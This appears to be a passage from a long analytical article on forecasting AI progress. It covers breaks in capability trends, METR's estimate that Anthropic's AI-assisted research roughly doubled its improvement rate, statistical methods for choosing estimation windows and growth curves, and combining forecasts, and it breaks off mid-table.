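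Other evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope. Taken alone, the eight records from o1-preview onwards rise by 13.5 points a year, with a 95% interval of about 10.5 to 16.5, so growth of 8.8 points a year is implausible. The pace since 2024 is therefore better established than the pace before it, and the size of the acceleration depends on both.

If reasoning models produced most of the speed-up, models without reasoning should have kept improving at close to the old rate. In a later table from Epoch AI, the best score among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year, which is much closer to the old rate than to the new one. But the comparison covers only about nine months, and several of the scores have intervals more than 5 points wide.

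The date alone would fit other causes equally well. Claude 3 Opus, for example, ended almost two years in which only OpenAI had set records, so stronger competition could also have raised the pace in early 2024. Epoch's fit to METR's time horizons puts the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. That is just after the release of o1-preview, but the breaks in the two series are six months apart, so neither date can be relied on much.

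### A second speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, claims a more recent break. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

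The estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's overall judgement also draws on other evidence and is less precise. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. That baseline period begins around the time of the 2024 acceleration that Epoch reported, so METR is describing a further acceleration.

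The 95% interval does not include all the uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and 1.1 would mean hardly any change. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

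If METR chose October 2025 for the comparison because the scores seemed to bend there, an interval that doesn't account for the search for that date is too narrow.

### One jump or a lasting change?

Anthropic's calculations give some support to the view that its public models show only one jump, at Claude Mythos. The company's record scores rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 above it.

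Mythos Preview's score fits both a single jump and a faster trend, so it was not enough on its own to tell which had occurred. The model appeared about six months after October 2025, and by then growth at 1.9 times the old rate would have put the record 6.1 points above the old trend. The two predictions differ more by October 2026, when the faster trend would put the record 12.2 points above the old trend and a single jump would leave it 5.8 points above.

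The later scores could only come from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because of data from unreleased models.

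The numbers only partly support Mowshowitz's claim that the unreleased models rule out a single jump. A single jump of 5.8 points would make the year's progress about 1.4 times the old pace, which is just below METR's 95% interval but within its wider range of 1.3 to 3. Several jumps in quick succession would also look much like a steeper trend, at least for a year or two.

How models are dated could also affect the comparison. Suppose a forecaster dates older models by their release but the newest one by the end of its training, two months before it would normally be released. Twelve months of progress would then seem to have taken ten, making growth look 20% faster. The internal scores make a lasting change the more likely explanation, but its size is still very uncertain.

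### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, at a rough guess 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, and other causes for the remaining 0.18. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

But METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, around the time of the break. The Indian Express adds that AI's contribution grew over time. The start of the speed-up therefore doesn't reliably show when AI began to matter, just as the April 2024 date doesn't reliably show the effect of reasoning models.

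The staff's estimates of AI's effect are much larger. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and Infobae notes that faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If it did, progress would be 12 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

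### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. Among other things, it removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress and a detailed description of the data METR had seen. It also refused a few of METR's data requests. Outsiders can test the public models, but they cannot test Models 2 to 4 or reconstruct the 80% estimate.

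Full publication might not have resolved the disagreement either. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

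Anthropic's public statements had already been more reassuring than its private ones. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low.

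Once Anthropic releases these models or others of similar ability, outsiders can better test the benchmark trend by running the models on public benchmarks and seeing whether the scores continue to pull away from the old trend.

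## Estimating growth after a break: how much old data to use

A forecaster who has found a break still has to estimate how fast the series is growing now. A growth rate fitted only to data from after the break is noisy, because there are few such data. Adding older data reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards the old rate.

How much old data a forecaster uses can change a forecast severalfold. In January 2026, METR fitted its trend in time horizons to three estimation windows, the stretches of past data used to fit a model. Extending each trend for a year from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in METR's table, gives very different results.

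| Estimation window | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 93 hours |

These figures predate the March correction, in which METR lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Cutting the starting value by the full 20% would reduce the forecasts to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, and the highest would still be almost five times the lowest.

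### The best weight on recent data

Instead of choosing one window, a forecaster can average a recent slope with a long-run slope estimated from separate, earlier data. The recent slope is right on average but has a large error variance, v2. The long-run slope has a smaller variance, v1, but differs from the current growth rate by d. If the recent slope gets weight w and the long-run slope gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the average is

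w²v2 + (1 − w)²(d² + v1)

The first term is the noise from the recent data, and the second is the bias and noise from the old data. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises the total:

w = (d² + v1) / (d² + v1 + v2)

At this weight, the expected squared error is w × v2. Since w is below 1, using old data always reduces the error at least slightly, provided the forecaster knows d.

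Suppose the recent slope is 4 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.8, and the long-run slope is 2 with a standard error of 0.2. The table gives the best average for several values of d. The last column is the square root of the expected squared error, which would be 0.8 if we used the recent slope alone.

| d (doublings a year) | Weight on recent slope | Combined slope | Growth in a year | Typical error of slope |
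|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2.1 | 4.3× | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2.6 | 6.2× | 0.45 |
| 1 | 62% | 3.2 | 9.4× | 0.63 |
| 2 | 86% | 3.7 | 13× | 0.74 |

In practice the forecaster has to estimate d from the observed gap between the slopes, g, which is 2 here. Noise inflates the squared gap, so on average g² exceeds d² by v1 + v2. Correcting for this gives the recent slope a weight of 1 − v2/g². The correction hardly matters in this example, where the weight becomes 84%. If the recent slope had a standard error of 1.5, however, the correction would lower its weight from 64% to 44%.

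Underestimating a large break leads to a larger error than assuming one that didn't happen. If the forecaster assumes d = 2 but the growth rate has not changed, the typical error is 0.69 doublings a year, which is below the 0.8 from using the recent slope alone. If the forecaster assumes d = 0.5 and the true change is 2, the error is 1.41.

The formula does not apply directly to METR's three rates because all three fits include the models released since 2024. A forecaster would first have to fit the earlier models separately.

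### Choosing the estimation window

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some data from before a break often gives better forecasts than discarding all of it, which had been economists' standard solution. They found that it is best to keep a larger share of the older data when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the data become noisier after it. The last two conditions apply to METR's series, whose newest time-horizon estimates are the least precise.

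Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, give the error for a simple case, in which a series grows by a constant amount plus noise each period and the constant changes once. With n observations from after the break and m from before it, estimating the growth rate adds this much to the squared forecast error:

λ²(m / (n + m))² + 1 / (n + m)

Here λ is the size of the break in standard deviations of the noise, and the unit of the result is the noise variance. The first term is the bias, which grows as the window reaches further back, and the second is the estimation noise, which shrinks. The sum is smallest at

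m = n / (2λ²n − 1)

If 2λ²n is 1 or less, there is no such limit and the forecaster should use all the data. With six observations after a break of half a standard deviation, the best window includes three older observations, which reduces the added error by 17%. With 24 observations after the same break, the best window includes only two older ones, and the reduction is 4%. If the break is one standard deviation, adding one older observation reduces the added error by only 2%, even when there are just six observations after the break.

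These calculations assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared five practical methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations:

- Estimate the break date and use only later data.
- Estimate the date and size of the break, and calculate the best window from them.
- Try many starting dates, forecast the last quarter of the data from each, and keep the one with the smallest errors. This is called cross-validation.
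- Average the forecasts from all starting dates, giving more weight to those with smaller errors.
- Average them all equally.

The second method comes closest to the theory, but it generally did slightly worse than using only the later data, because errors in the estimated date and size of the break outweighed its advantage. In one set-up with a small break after observation 25, the average estimated date was observation 16. Estimating the date first worked better after large breaks, which are easier to date, while averaging over windows without dating the break worked better after small ones. Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that estimating the date and then cross-validating is generally the more robust approach.

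That advice is hard to follow with AI data. METR's January table covers only 11 record-setting models, so the last quarter of the series would be about three models. A chance error in measuring one of them could determine which window is chosen. Pesaran and Timmermann also recommend at least two to three observations for each estimated parameter, or four to six for a straight line, which leaves few windows to compare.

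### Averaging windows and discounting old data

Averaging forecasts over several estimation windows avoids having to date the break. The forecaster fits the same model to the latest 10 observations, the latest 20 and so on, then averages the forecasts with equal weights. The newest observations count most because they are in every window.

Pesaran and Pick proved that, after a single break, this average has less bias than a forecast from the longest window. They calculated that, with 100 observations, averaging lowers the squared error by up to 0.39 noise variances if growth changed by one standard deviation of the noise 20 periods ago, and raises it by at most about 0.01 noise variances if there was no break. Averaging did better than dating the break and keeping only later data for breaks of up to 0.75 standard deviations, but worse for breaks of one standard deviation.

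Pesaran and Pick then forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, using data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows gave errors about 3% smaller than dating the breaks did. But a single window containing all past data did almost as well, so most of the gain came from not trying to date breaks in very noisy data.

Discounting also keeps all the data but gives observations less weight as they age. An observation k periods old gets weight γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, an observation three periods old counts about half as much as the newest, and the estimated average growth rate is about as precise as one from nine equally weighted observations. Extending the series further back adds little precision because the oldest observations get almost no weight.

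Choosing γ is therefore much like choosing a window. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, γ = 0.95 did better than averaging over windows after larger breaks and worse after small ones. The reverse was true for γ = 0.99.

### Methods that follow the latest observation

Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, studies a more extreme approach, which forecasts that the next period's growth will equal the latest period's. If x_T is the logarithm of the latest value, the forecast is

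x̂_(T+1) = x_T + (x_T − x_(T−1))

Econometricians call this double differencing, because it assumes that the change in the growth rate is zero on average. After a slope change, the forecast misses once and then uses the new rate. After a sudden level shift, one forecast counts the jump as growth, and later forecasts use the correct rate again. The forecaster doesn't need to know what caused the break, because the latest growth already includes its effects.

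In Hendry's illustration, based on British money demand, a standard model that still pulls forecasts towards the old equilibrium after a shift errs by about 5% every period. Double differencing reduces the error to about 0.5%.

An intercept correction keeps the old model but adds its latest error to the next forecast, which *Seeing into the Future* describes as putting the forecast "back on track":

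corrected forecast = x̂_(T+1) + (x_T − x̂_T)

This raises the whole line once, which repairs a level shift but not a slope change.

Both methods treat noise in the latest observation as real change. If each observation has independent noise with variance σ², a full intercept correction doubles the variance of the next forecast's error, from σ² to 2σ². After a jump of size S, the best fraction of the latest error to add to the forecast is S²/(S² + σ²), which is the weighting formula from above with d = S, v1 = 0 and v2 = σ². This fraction is 50% when the jump equals the noise's standard deviation, σ, and 90% when the jump is three times as large.

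Double differencing amplifies measurement errors more, because an error in the latest growth rate repeats in every future period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and METR's January table lists their time horizons as 214 and 320 minutes. If that growth rate continued for a year, the horizon would reach about 20 hours. On METR's older task set, the same models had horizons of 138 and 289 minutes. Applying the growth rate between those two estimates to the same 320 minutes gives 63 hours after a year, so a change of tasks alone would have tripled the forecast.

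Measuring growth over a longer span reduces this noise but slows the response to a break, so the forecaster must again choose a window. Hendry notes that if a break comes after the forecast, the bias is as bad as the standard model's.

### Borrowing information from earlier regimes

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the growth rates of different regimes as related rather than identical. In a simple version, each regime's true slope comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each estimated slope is the true slope plus noise. If the forecaster has data on one earlier regime and no prior view of μ, the best estimate of the current slope is again a weighted average, with

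w = (2τ² + v1) / (2τ² + v1 + v2)

This formula differs from the earlier one only in replacing d² with 2τ², the variance of the difference between two independent draws. In the earlier example, with slopes of 4 and 2, τ = 1 gives the recent slope 76% of the weight, for a combined slope of 3.5 doublings a year. With τ = 0.5, the weight is 46% and the combined slope is 2.9. As new data arrive, v2 shrinks and the weight on the recent slope moves towards 1, so the forecaster never has to decide when to drop the old regime.

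AI series have had two or three regimes at most, too few for the model to learn much about τ from how much their slopes varied, so τ comes largely from the forecaster's prior. A similar problem comes up in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which fits Bayesian models to METR's data. One participant points out that with a single human time per task, estimates of how much those times vary would depend mostly on the prior.

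The periods before and after a break can also share features other than their growth rates. In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) models changes in Airbnb's lead times during the pandemic. He argues that fitting separate models before and after a break discards information. His model assumes the same short-run behaviour throughout and adds a shift that takes effect gradually. Its 80% intervals contained 79.6% of outcomes, compared with 66.1% for a model with a separate effect for each period, though the two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate. Katz's model had no such advantage for lengths of stay, which did not shift steadily in one direction after the break.

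Prior information helps most when data are scarce. Sprangers and colleagues compared a neural network trained only on artificial series with the same network trained on the real series it had to forecast. The network trained on artificial series had errors up to 34% smaller when only a few dozen real observations were available, but the other did better with the full history. A classical statistical method beat both in most of the tests, so a short series alone is not a reason to use a complicated model.

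### Which of METR's rates to use

All three extrapolations of METR's data start from Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon of 320 minutes instead of the trend line's value at the model's release date. This amounts to a full intercept correction, so any error in the measurement carries over to the forecast. METR's confidence interval is 170 to 729 minutes, which alone gives the 37-hour forecast a range of 20 to 84 hours, almost as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts.

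The 196.5-day doubling time comes from a single line through all the record-setting models since 2019. This assumes a constant growth rate, which conflicts with the evidence for faster progress since 2024. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. The seven-month doubling time in that paper implied only 2.4-fold growth.

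The long-run rate could still give the best forecast if the speed-up was temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it took a sizeable share. The post estimates that two years of fast growth would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be. In that case the speed-up was a level shift spread over two years, and the forecaster should keep the new level but return to the old slope. The 19-hour forecast assumes that growth returns to the old slope immediately.

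A reader commented on the post that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, which offers some support for a slowdown. The 50% horizon showed no such clear change, and the post's author wanted more data before calling the change a trend.

The 88.6-day doubling time uses only models released since 2024. It makes the most sense if the growth rate rose permanently around then, but it is also the least robust estimate. METR's older task set gave 108.9 days for the same period, which would reduce the forecast from 93 hours to 54. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The growth rate since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

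Even shorter windows quickly become useless. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's data can show a trend over several years but not over short periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. In February 2026, the blogger akimakimov used the previous six months of data to calculate a doubling time of 45.5 days in *AGI Progress Journal*. At that rate, the 320 minutes would grow to about 1,400 hours in a year.

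The 130.8-day doubling time is estimated from data starting with GPT-4 in 2023, the earliest model that METR re-estimated on its new tasks. Starting there keeps the measurements consistent, but it isn't evidence that the trend broke in 2023. The window happens to resemble what Pesaran and Timmermann recommend when few noisy observations follow a moderate break, because it adds about a year of older data. METR's interval for this rate, 107 to 161 days, gives forecasts of 26 to 57 hours before allowing for error in the starting value.

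The evidence available in January 2026 therefore favoured a rate between the two faster ones, unless the forecaster had a specific reason to expect a slowdown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, reports a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which was closer to the long-run trend.

The three rates implied horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The third-hand report put Astra's horizon at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is between the values implied by the two faster rates. METR had changed its task set by the time of that report, so the figure is only weak evidence against the long-run rate.

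## Choosing among growth curves that all fit the past

The current growth rate is enough to forecast a few months ahead. A forecast several years ahead also depends on whether that rate will stay constant, rise or fall, and a forecaster assumes an answer when choosing which curve to fit.

### What each curve assumes

A straight line on a log scale means a quantity H grows in proportion to its size, or dH/dt = kH. This makes sense if the inputs to AI research, such as computing power, grow by a constant percentage each year and keep producing the same proportional gains. A piecewise line assumes this kind of growth between breaks, but a development such as a new training method can change the slope.

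Other curves let the growth rate change continuously. If log H follows a quadratic, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year. If log H follows an exponential, the rate rises by a fixed percentage. A hyperbola rises faster still and reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must stop fitting before then, because no real quantity becomes infinite. It describes strong feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In the simplest case dH/dt = kH², so doubling H also doubles its growth rate. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research, also allows for faster-than-exponential growth.

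A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out exponential but slows as it approaches a ceiling L:

dH/dt = kH(1 − H/L)

An epidemic slows when few people are left to infect, and a product's spread slows when few potential users remain. In AI, growth might slow because a training method has limited potential. A sigmoid's yearly gains start to shrink after its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling.

The table compares five curves that all start at 1 and initially grow at three doublings a year. In the three accelerating curves, the growth rate at first rises by one doubling a year each year. The hyperbola becomes infinite after six years, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 10.

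| Shape | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Straight line on a log scale | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Quadratic on a log scale | 3.1 | 11 | 256 | 12,000 |
| Exponential on a log scale | 3.1 | 12 | 370 | 45,000 |
| Hyperbola on a log scale | 3.1 | 12 | 512 | 260,000 |

After six months, the highest value is only 1.2 times the lowest, which is well within the error of a single time horizon. The curves agree at first because any smooth curve is approximately

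level + slope × t + ½ × curvature × t²

over a short period. Past data show the level and slope fairly well but the curvature poorly, and the effect of the curvature grows with the square of time. In the quadratic, it adds an eighth of a doubling after six months and two doublings after two years.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which curves would have predicted AI progress best. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch built the last two indices with item response theory, the method behind the ECI.

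Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are parameters that Epoch estimated.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | one line, with a bend if the BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
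| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch fitted the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the linear curve means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means its growth rate rises exponentially.

The results could also depend on which models the analysis includes, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways:

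- Only models that beat every earlier model.
- All the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- The best score so far on each day, which stays flat between records.
- The same daily series with a straight line between records, so that more frequent releases do not by themselves look like faster progress.

Epoch backtested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to a starting date, recorded its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated. The starting dates ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML, late enough to give each curve at least four or five points. Epoch measured the RMSE for the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use six months as the main test, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having only a short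 history to test on.

The reasoning split did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. Epoch's earlier model of a break in the ECI required its two lines to meet, so it could not include a jump. The reasoning split suggests a simple forecast in which progress continues at the new rate without accelerating further.

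Epoch cautions that the division between the two kinds of model is not clean, because around the same time companies also started using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them.

The backtest probably also makes the split look better than it should. Epoch chose this division in 2026, when everyone knew how much reasoning models had improved, but a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw a separate line for models that did not yet exist. The piecewise curve is a fairer test of what someone could have predicted, because its bend is estimated from the data.

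### Why several curves stayed in contention

To check how much each ranking depended on individual observations, Epoch left out one observation at a time, or a block covering a tenth of the period for the daily series, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these comparisons joined the set of best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer observations, one win was enough. Epoch describes the check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

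On each of the three measures, several faster-than-linear curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test can hardly distinguish these curves. In the example above, the three accelerating curves differ by less than 1% after six months, but the hyperbola is 22 times as high as the quadratic after three years. The tests also share most of their data. Only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024, when the ECI tests began, and the study's publication.

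None of the eight curves is a sigmoid. Epoch constrained the smooth curves to bend only upwards, so only the piecewise line and the reasoning split could represent a slowdown. The study is good evidence that progress accelerated, but it didn't test whether growth was approaching a ceiling.

On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because the record before reasoning models is short, or because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and recent training has not focused on such conditions.

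The steeper slope on the other three measures comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so companies can use reinforcement learning to improve their models directly. According to Newsroom America, this is harder for work such as choosing a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

### The case for a sigmoid

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a coming plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth does. The paper uses the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future, but the paper's sigmoid puts it on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

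Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, or a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 340, or about 18 minutes, for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in log minutes. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models most of the weight. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 138 minutes counts almost twice as much as predicting 14 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues measured both curves' errors on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons.

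Their second model represents AI ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b(t) × [1 + γ₂ × r(t)]

Here h is the time horizon, b(t) is the ability of the base model, and r(t) is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The parameters γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale of each part. When b and r are both sigmoids, the estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible splines for b and r, but the sigmoids fitted best.

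Ge and colleagues explain the apparently steady growth as a series of technologies that each rise and level off. Suppose there are three, each multiplying ability by the same factor every year while it is new. Total growth is fastest while all three are improving, slows as each levels off, and ends when the last one does. They prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. Extending METR's line then means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace those that level off.

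Evidence that reasoning models contributed to the 2024 acceleration gives the idea some support, but the simplified model in the proof cannot produce an acceleration. The proportional growth rate of a sigmoid always falls, and so does that of a product of sigmoids. The fitted model avoids this problem because the factor 1 + γ₂r(t) barely changes while reasoning is weak, then grows quickly. Ge and colleagues accept that the multiplication is an assumption that still needs testing.

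### How the sigmoid compared with later models

The single sigmoid implies a low ceiling, below about 5.3 hours. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection point and had a horizon of 138 minutes on the task set that Ge and colleagues used. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the curve can be off by at most about 20 minutes for any one model, so it was no higher than about 158 minutes when GPT-5 came out and lower than that at the inflection point. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling must be below about 316 minutes.

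Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model on their list and had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task set. But METR's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, was too wide for this model alone to refute the sigmoid. The estimated inflection point was also uncertain, because it depended on horizons of roughly one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite.

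METR measured later models on a newer task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours, twice the adjusted ceiling. Measurements at this length are somewhat uncertain because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other times. Even so, the gap is too large for a plateau in 2025 to be plausible.

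METR's original trend also forecast too little growth. If the record had grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the newer tasks at the rate seen since 2019, it would have reached about 8.5 hours by April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. At the rate seen since 2024, it would have reached about 15 hours. So the later results are evidence against the old growth rate as well as the sigmoid.

The two-technology model is harder to reject. At its June 2026 inflection point, reasoning had contributed half of its eventual maximum and base ability more than half of its maximum, so the model allows less than fourfold growth in the time horizon after that date. METR's November update still found exponential growth on checkable tasks, but five months is too short for the time horizon to have quadrupled. If growth continues for longer, Ge and colleagues' general approach could fit it by adding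 a third technology, so only a version with a fixed number of technologies makes a testable forecast.

The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its stated aim is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply from Astral Codex Ten, points out that the next model released after the analysis was far from the sigmoid's projection. It compares the paper to official forecasts of birth rates and solar power, which repeatedly predicted that a trend would flatten just after the forecast date. These cases were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such predictions are wrong. The post also describes a trend that did flatten. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each raised the airspeed record, which then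 stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Ge and colleagues' model describes the same pattern.

### Why the data hardly show a ceiling

Let E be the exponential that a sigmoid follows at the start. The sigmoid's equation can be rearranged to give

H = E × (1 − H/L)

so a sigmoid at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. METR says its errors have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction. A sigmoid falls short of the exponential by that much only at half its ceiling.

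The table shows time horizons in hours under four assumptions about the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 8 months | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 64 | 60 | 39 | 15 |
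| 3 years | 512 | 339 | 84 | 19 |

During the first year, ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours give values at most 7% apart. Even the 20-hour ceiling is harder to detect than the table suggests, because a forecaster doesn't know the original exponential and has to estimate it from the same data. Suppose the true ceiling is 20 hours and METR measures seven models without error, one every two months from the start to the end of the first year. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.6 months passes within 4% of all seven values. That exponential reaches 216 hours by the end of the third year, when the true value is 19 hours.

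Measurement errors of more than a few per cent can therefore hide a real ceiling or suggest a false one. Adding models from the same year reduces random errors slowly, since halving them takes four times as many models. Waiting helps more because, until growth visibly slows, the shortfall roughly doubles each time the horizon doubles. But once the slowdown is visible, the forecast is much less useful as a warning.

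To predict a ceiling earlier, forecasters need evidence about its cause, such as a shortage of chips or training data. METR looked for such limits during its study of Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

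An Astral Codex Ten post proposes using Lindy's Law for a trend whose causes are unknown. The law takes the time since the trend last changed as the median time until it changes again. In the post's version, a trend that has lasted A years has a probability of A/(A + s) of lasting another s years. The post was written seven years into what it calls the scaling era, which it dates from 2019, so the probability of a change within two years is 22%. But the growth rate appears to have changed in 2024, and counting from then raises the probability to about 50%. The rule doesn't indicate whether growth would slow down or speed up.

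## Combining several forecasts into one

When several estimation windows or growth curves fit the past about equally well, a forecaster can combine their forecasts instead of choosing one. In 1969, the economists Bates and Granger showed how to improve in principle on an equal-weight average by basing each forecast's weight on the size of its errors and how strongly they correlate with the other forecasts' errors.

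### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts are both right on average. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

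If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is proportional to the inverse of its error variance. The formula for averaging a recent and a long-run slope uses this rule, with the long-run slope's squared bias added to its variance.

In the table, the first forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 1 doubling and the second's have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, so the variances are 1 and 2.25.

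| Correlation of errors | Best weight on first forecast | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
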